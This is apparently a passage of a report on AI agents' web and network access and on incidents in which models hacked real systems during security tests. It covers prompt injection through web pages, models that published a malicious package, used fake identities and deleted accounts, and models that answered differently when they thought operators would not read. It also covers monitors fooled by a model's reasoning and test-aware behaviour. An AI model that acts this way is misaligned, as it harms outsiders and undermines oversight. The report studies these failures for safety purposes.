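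Indexed mode is a compromise between fresh results and protection from hostile pages. In the agent-framework case, a live query could return a headline about the attack even if OpenAI hadn't stored the article yet. Codex could then read the full article only if OpenAI's server approved its address, and the customer can't add addresses to the approved set. Vaughan also warns that a search result's short excerpt can contain planted text. Because the queries run live, this mode wouldn't suit a firm that needs to keep its queries from outside search providers.

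Vaughan rates the danger of prompt injection as minimal in cached mode and describes the cached pages as sanitised. OpenAI, however, claims only that the cache reduces exposure to arbitrary live pages, and Khodayari and colleagues found planted text on thousands of pages stored by Common Crawl. Vaughan's table also lists no danger when search is disabled, but that can be true only of the search tool. A programming agent also reads project files, which can contain planted text.

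When a customer gives Codex full access, which removes the sandbox and the requests for approval, search switches from cached to live by default. The same setting therefore lets the agent read more private files, receive text from any site and send data out. OpenAI doesn't recommend this arrangement on an ordinary machine. It warns that even in a container, a closed environment that many programmers use, a malicious project could steal everything inside, including the user's Codex login.

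Live search can expose Codex to dangers besides data theft. Vaughan cites a May 2026 disclosure by the security company Cymulate showing that a specially written web page could make Codex run an attacker's program on a Windows computer. The attack combined planted text with a trick that replaced a legitimate program with a malicious one.

Customers who want live results can limit them to sites they choose. This is useful if the sites publish only their own material, as a programming language's official documentation site does. It helps less with a site like GitHub, which is on Vaughan's suggested list, because strangers can post bug reports containing planted text there.

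A search mode also applies only to the search tool. *Key Findings for Codex's Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, reports tests of how Codex reads web pages. The search tool returned excerpts of text rather than whole pages, but Codex could get a page's original contents by running curl, a common download program. The largest download was about 3.1 million characters. These tests didn't involve data theft, but they show that an agent can fetch a live page without using its search tool.

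If a customer turns on network access for such programs, the programs can connect to any outside destination unless the customer also turns on a separate filter, which allows only the destinations they list. Turning on the filter alone doesn't give the programs network access.

Search is live by default in agents that developers build with OpenAI's tools, so a team that moves a task from Codex to its own agent could switch from stored pages to live ones without anyone deciding to. OpenAI explains that if developers leave out the search tool, the agent has no built-in search, even if the prompt asks for it.

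### Amazon's stored search

AWS offers search over stored web pages for some of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6. If a page the model requests is not in the cache, the model may report this or answer from the best information it has, so a user who needs a specific source should check that the answer cites it.

AWS's settings differ from OpenAI's mainly in requiring two permissions for live access. The developer's request must allow it, and the customer's administrator must grant permission to the account that sends the request. Requests allow live access by default, but AWS's standard permissions don't include the account permission. A developer who forgets to change the default therefore still gets stored pages, along with a note from the model that it couldn't reach the outside web. When customers run Codex through AWS, Codex turns off live access in every request.

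AWS does not offer live search yet, but says a future release may add it for customers who have granted the second permission and left the request setting on. An administrator who grants that permission now because it seems harmless might later find that searches now leave Amazon's network. It is safer to withhold the permission until somebody needs it.

AWS offers the service in three US regions and keeps each search within the region where it started. This may help customers with rules about where their data can go, but it does not affect whether the stored pages are accurate or contain planted text.

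### Models on isolated networks

Some government agencies can't send their questions to a company's servers over the internet. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no connection to the public internet. This is much stricter than a government ChatGPT workspace with offline search, where questions still go to OpenAI's computers and only the web pages are stored copies.

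On an isolated network, a model that follows instructions planted in a document cannot send data directly to an attacker's server. Somebody can still copy such a document onto the network, and the instructions can distort an analyst's report. Someone inside could also carry stolen data out. New documents and models arrive only when staff bring them in, so the age of the information depends on how often they do.

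A company can build a small version of this with Codex, which can use a model that runs on the company's own machine. Vaughan recommends disabling web search entirely for this setup, since indexed mode needs a connection. The search and sandbox settings control what the agent looks up and which programs it runs, but Codex itself can also check for updates and send usage statistics, which OpenAI lets users control separately. A firm that needs real isolation should block the connections at its firewall or unplug the machine from the network, because it could easily miss one of the settings.

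## Cases in which models misjudged the date or their connection to the internet

One missed setting can leave a model online while its operators believe it is isolated. In 2026, Anthropic found that several of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests in which they had been told they had no internet access. The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. Assistants make a milder mistake of this kind in ordinary use when they assume that the present day is the date their training text ends.

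### Assistants that denied the date

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. Its training text ended in 2024, and it had no live connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting. It dismissed his proof as fake images and engineered search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*. The model accepted the date and apologised after its own search tool gave it live information.

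Gemini 3 had some reason to trust its own search tool over a user's evidence, since users can forge screenshots, but much less reason to be so sure of the year. Developers take months to train, test and release a model, so a model whose training data ends in 2024 should expect most of its users to be writing in 2025 or later. An old training cutoff does less harm if the model allows for the time that has passed since then.

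Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other people described similar disputes, including some over who held political office. People share these stories because they are funny, so the stories can't show how often such disputes happen.

Search can correct the mistake only if the model uses it. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking a Gemini coding agent to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add references for some statements about a war, but none of the links worked. It then said it had thought 2026 was in the future. When the user asked Gemini through its ordinary website, it gave several current links.

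A model can also do its job while treating real events as fictional in its reasoning. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, describes using Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. That may make little difference to the editing, but it could matter a great deal if the model were an agent with access to real computers.

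### Four security tests with an open connection

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. In July 2026 the company searched 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access and found three incidents in which models had entered outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. The search had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

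All four incidents took place in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

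In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of the incidents, which involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

| Model | How its reasoning described the surroundings | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
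| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Entered the systems of a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | A replica of the internet | Entered one unrelated organisation's systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
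| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | The model reached its limit on tokens |

PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Any waiting rule depends on this kind of early checking.

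The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other machines.

The research model also lost its target, which had been set to shut down after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real. At one point it suggested that the true date might not be June 2026 and that the test might be running in a "future-dated, hermetically sealed replica". (Anthropic's description of the figure attributes this line to Mythos 5, but the caption and the surrounding section concern the research model.)

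Mythos 5 reasoned in a similar way. It took the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged. It treated the websites' genuine security certificates as further proof because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued them. A model in real use will often encounter dates and names from after its training cutoff, so their unfamiliarity is very weak evidence of a fake. The instructions made the mistake easier, because if the model really had been offline, every working website would have had to be an imitation.

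### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the models could have recognised the real internet by showing fresh copies of each model the evidence from its run, one piece at a time and without the rest of the transcript. They compared the copies' judgements with what the original model had written when it saw the same evidence.

| Judgement | Mythos 5 | Research model |
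|---|---|---|
| Real, when shown out of context | 79% | 66% |
| Real, during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Simulated, during the run | 72% | 38% |
| Ambiguous or no view, during the run | 27% | 31% |

The figures for Mythos 5 cover its whole run, while those for the research model cover only the period when it was debating the question. That accounts for part of the difference between the two models.

The comparison also overstates the bias somewhat, because the original models were given an instruction that there was no internet access and the fresh copies were not. It was reasonable for the original models to give that instruction some weight.

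But the instruction stayed the same throughout Mythos 5's run, while the model's answers changed. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the package was published, at around action 1,400. The model had more evidence by then that the internet was real, so it should have been more willing to admit the possibility.

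The research model was more candid. When the researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it conceded this at least partly every time and changed its conclusion in 28% of answers. But when they replayed the period of debate, it again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

### Why the stated belief may not have caused the behaviour

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. The researchers tested this by resampling. They edited the transcript just before the model committed to the package plan, adding hints that the systems were real, and ran the model again from there.

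The hints raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without them. At an earlier point in the transcript, it did so in between 74% and 89% of runs, whether the researchers added hints that the situation was real, hints that it was simulated, or no hints.

When the researchers added a line saying unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet and wasn't a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

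One interpretation is that Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation affected its behavior, and only certainty that the target was real was enough to stop it. A model that writes that a target might be real may still think it probably isn't. The other interpretation is that Mythos 5 would have continued with its task anyway, and used the simulation as a justification until an explicit statement that the target was real made this impossible.

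Several results favour the second interpretation. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It also admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. A model that was mistaken would have no reason to answer differently in private.

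The timing of a reminder also mattered more than it should have. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it read the message immediately before acting, but 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since reading it. The message was still true three turns later, so the model's own recent activity seems to have led it to continue.

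The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool's output showed signs that the model was representing them as real. Such tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers this result only weakly suggestive.

A belief that it was in a simulation can't explain the Opus 4.7 incident, because when asked, the model described its target as a real company 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the company's systems. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years barely reduced the share of runs in which the model interacted with the company's site, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was harmless reading. A direct instruction from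 the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 needed to be told what it was allowed to do, and more facts about its surroundings would have made little difference.

Belief seems to have mattered more for the research model. In replays from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. That fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and rose to 100% when they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying the company was real. When they showed it only clear evidence of a real internet during its earlier debate, it never attacked the real systems, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

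The researchers also changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty. It then did so in every run, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An exit like this is an easy safeguard to add, and the early Opus 4.6 might have caused no harm if its command to end the task had worked.

### Anthropic's change of explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It said the models attacked real systems because they had been misinformed, and that their belief that they were in a simulation was "arguably" reasonable. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest at the time, had stopped on its own.

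By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed as causes poor operational security and two alignment problems: biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. The September assessment kept both alignment problems and provided most of the evidence for them. In it, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

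The experiments also made the research model's decision to stop, the encouraging part of the July account, less reassuring. The model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision may have been lucky. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had roughly an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹²). Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have carried on indefinitely.

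The September account fits the evidence better, but the July one wasn't entirely wrong. The instructions were false, and in one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Both were flaws in the tests, though a model with better judgement would have coped with them.

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5's final training also left out some tasks designed to teach models to accept failure and respect limits, because Anthropic suspected they made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

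### Would isolation have been enough?

Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and this is almost certainly right. The models didn't have to break out of anything, because someone had left an internet connection open. Mythos 5 couldn't have published anything on PyPI without a connection, whatever it believed.

Anthropic also says that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers. This is compatible with the earlier view, which is about these four incidents. Isolation can fail even when nobody leaves a connection open. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Configuration mistakes also recur. OpenAI later said that Irregular had found a case in which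 OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it reviews. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents tested.

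The August post sets out rules for outside testers, who should check the isolation before every test, make sure the task can be solved, and monitor each run as it happens. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas a model that trusts the now-false claim will mistake real websites for fakes.

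Clear limits in the instructions may help less than Anthropic first hoped. In July it thought that the models probably wouldn't have used the internet if the instructions had explained what was in scope. The later finding that a reminder became much less effective within three turns is a reason to doubt this, since these runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions. However, the researchers inserted that reminder when the model was already close to causing harm, and a limit stated at the start might have kept it from getting that close.

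### METR's investigation

Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and has a commercial interest in how people judge them. Anthropic has therefore agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

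On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had received access to its systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its conclusions without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December, but two of its other publications are easy to mistake for such findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own risk report and was written under older terms that let the company veto publication. A METR report of 5 November is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian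 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### A test with deliberate internet access

In another government-run test in July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with the developers' safeguards switched off. In 10 of the runs, models took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

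In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

In this case, Mythos 5 had worked out both the date and that it was connected to the internet. "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real," it wrote, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. (GitHub hosted the project.) Getting these facts right wasn't enough to make it stop, because it seems to have shifted the assumption of a simulation from the website to its users and concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

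UK AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edit didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

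UK AISI's results reflect worse on the model than Anthropic's, in which a plain statement did stop the original upload. The difference may be due to where the statement appeared. Anthropic's researchers put it immediately before the action, while UK AISI's was in a summary of past work. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that older text influences Mythos 5 much less.

The behaviour also varied a lot between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the UK run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An incident involving one unusually reckless model is therefore poor evidence of how often other models would do the same.

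UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment soon enough as models improved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

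### Models that suspect a test

Cutting off internet access protects outsiders, but it makes a test less like real use, and a model may notice. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 it tested considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have been convinced that it was, but testers still saw very little of how it behaves when it doesn't consider the possibility.

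Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and the model raises the possibility of a test in 960 of them. If the model misbehaves 3% of the time when it doesn't raise that possibility, the other 40 trials would contain about one case of misbehaviour on average, with a 30% chance of none (0.97⁴⁰). Even in those 40 trials, the possibility of a test may have affected the model's behaviour, because models don't write down everything that influences them.

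The 96% figure would be less worrying if Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility just as often in real work, because its behavior in tests would then be a fair guide. Gemini 3 treated a genuine newsletter as fiction, which shows that a model can have such thoughts outside tests too. Testers need to know how much the two rates differ, but this figure covers only tests.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement could come from better training, from recognising the tests, or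 from both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of newer models in the GitHub case.

Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic built a simulated version of its incidents in which the only way to get the flag was to go beyond the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all these cases the model's reasoning described the systems or the people as fake, this time correctly. A model that would never harm a real person might act the same way if it believed the people were fake.

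Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because the models' arguments for being in a simulation were often invalid, and a model that reaches this conclusion through bad reasoning in a test may also do so in the real world. Mythos 5 had done this on PyPI.

A clean result in a sealed test is harder to interpret. Chalmers's proposal to watch systems in simulated worlds before trusting them has the same difficulty, since a system that suspects it is being watched may behave well only while it believes that. Testers can make simulations more convincing, but Anthropic admits that this is difficult, partly because a language model writes the simulated people's messages and they read that way. A live internet connection removes many such clues but puts real people at risk. UK AISI is now building finer controls over what its test systems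 can reach, hoping to keep some of the realism without the open internet. Anthropic also reviews transcripts of its models' everyday work inside the company, where the tasks are real.
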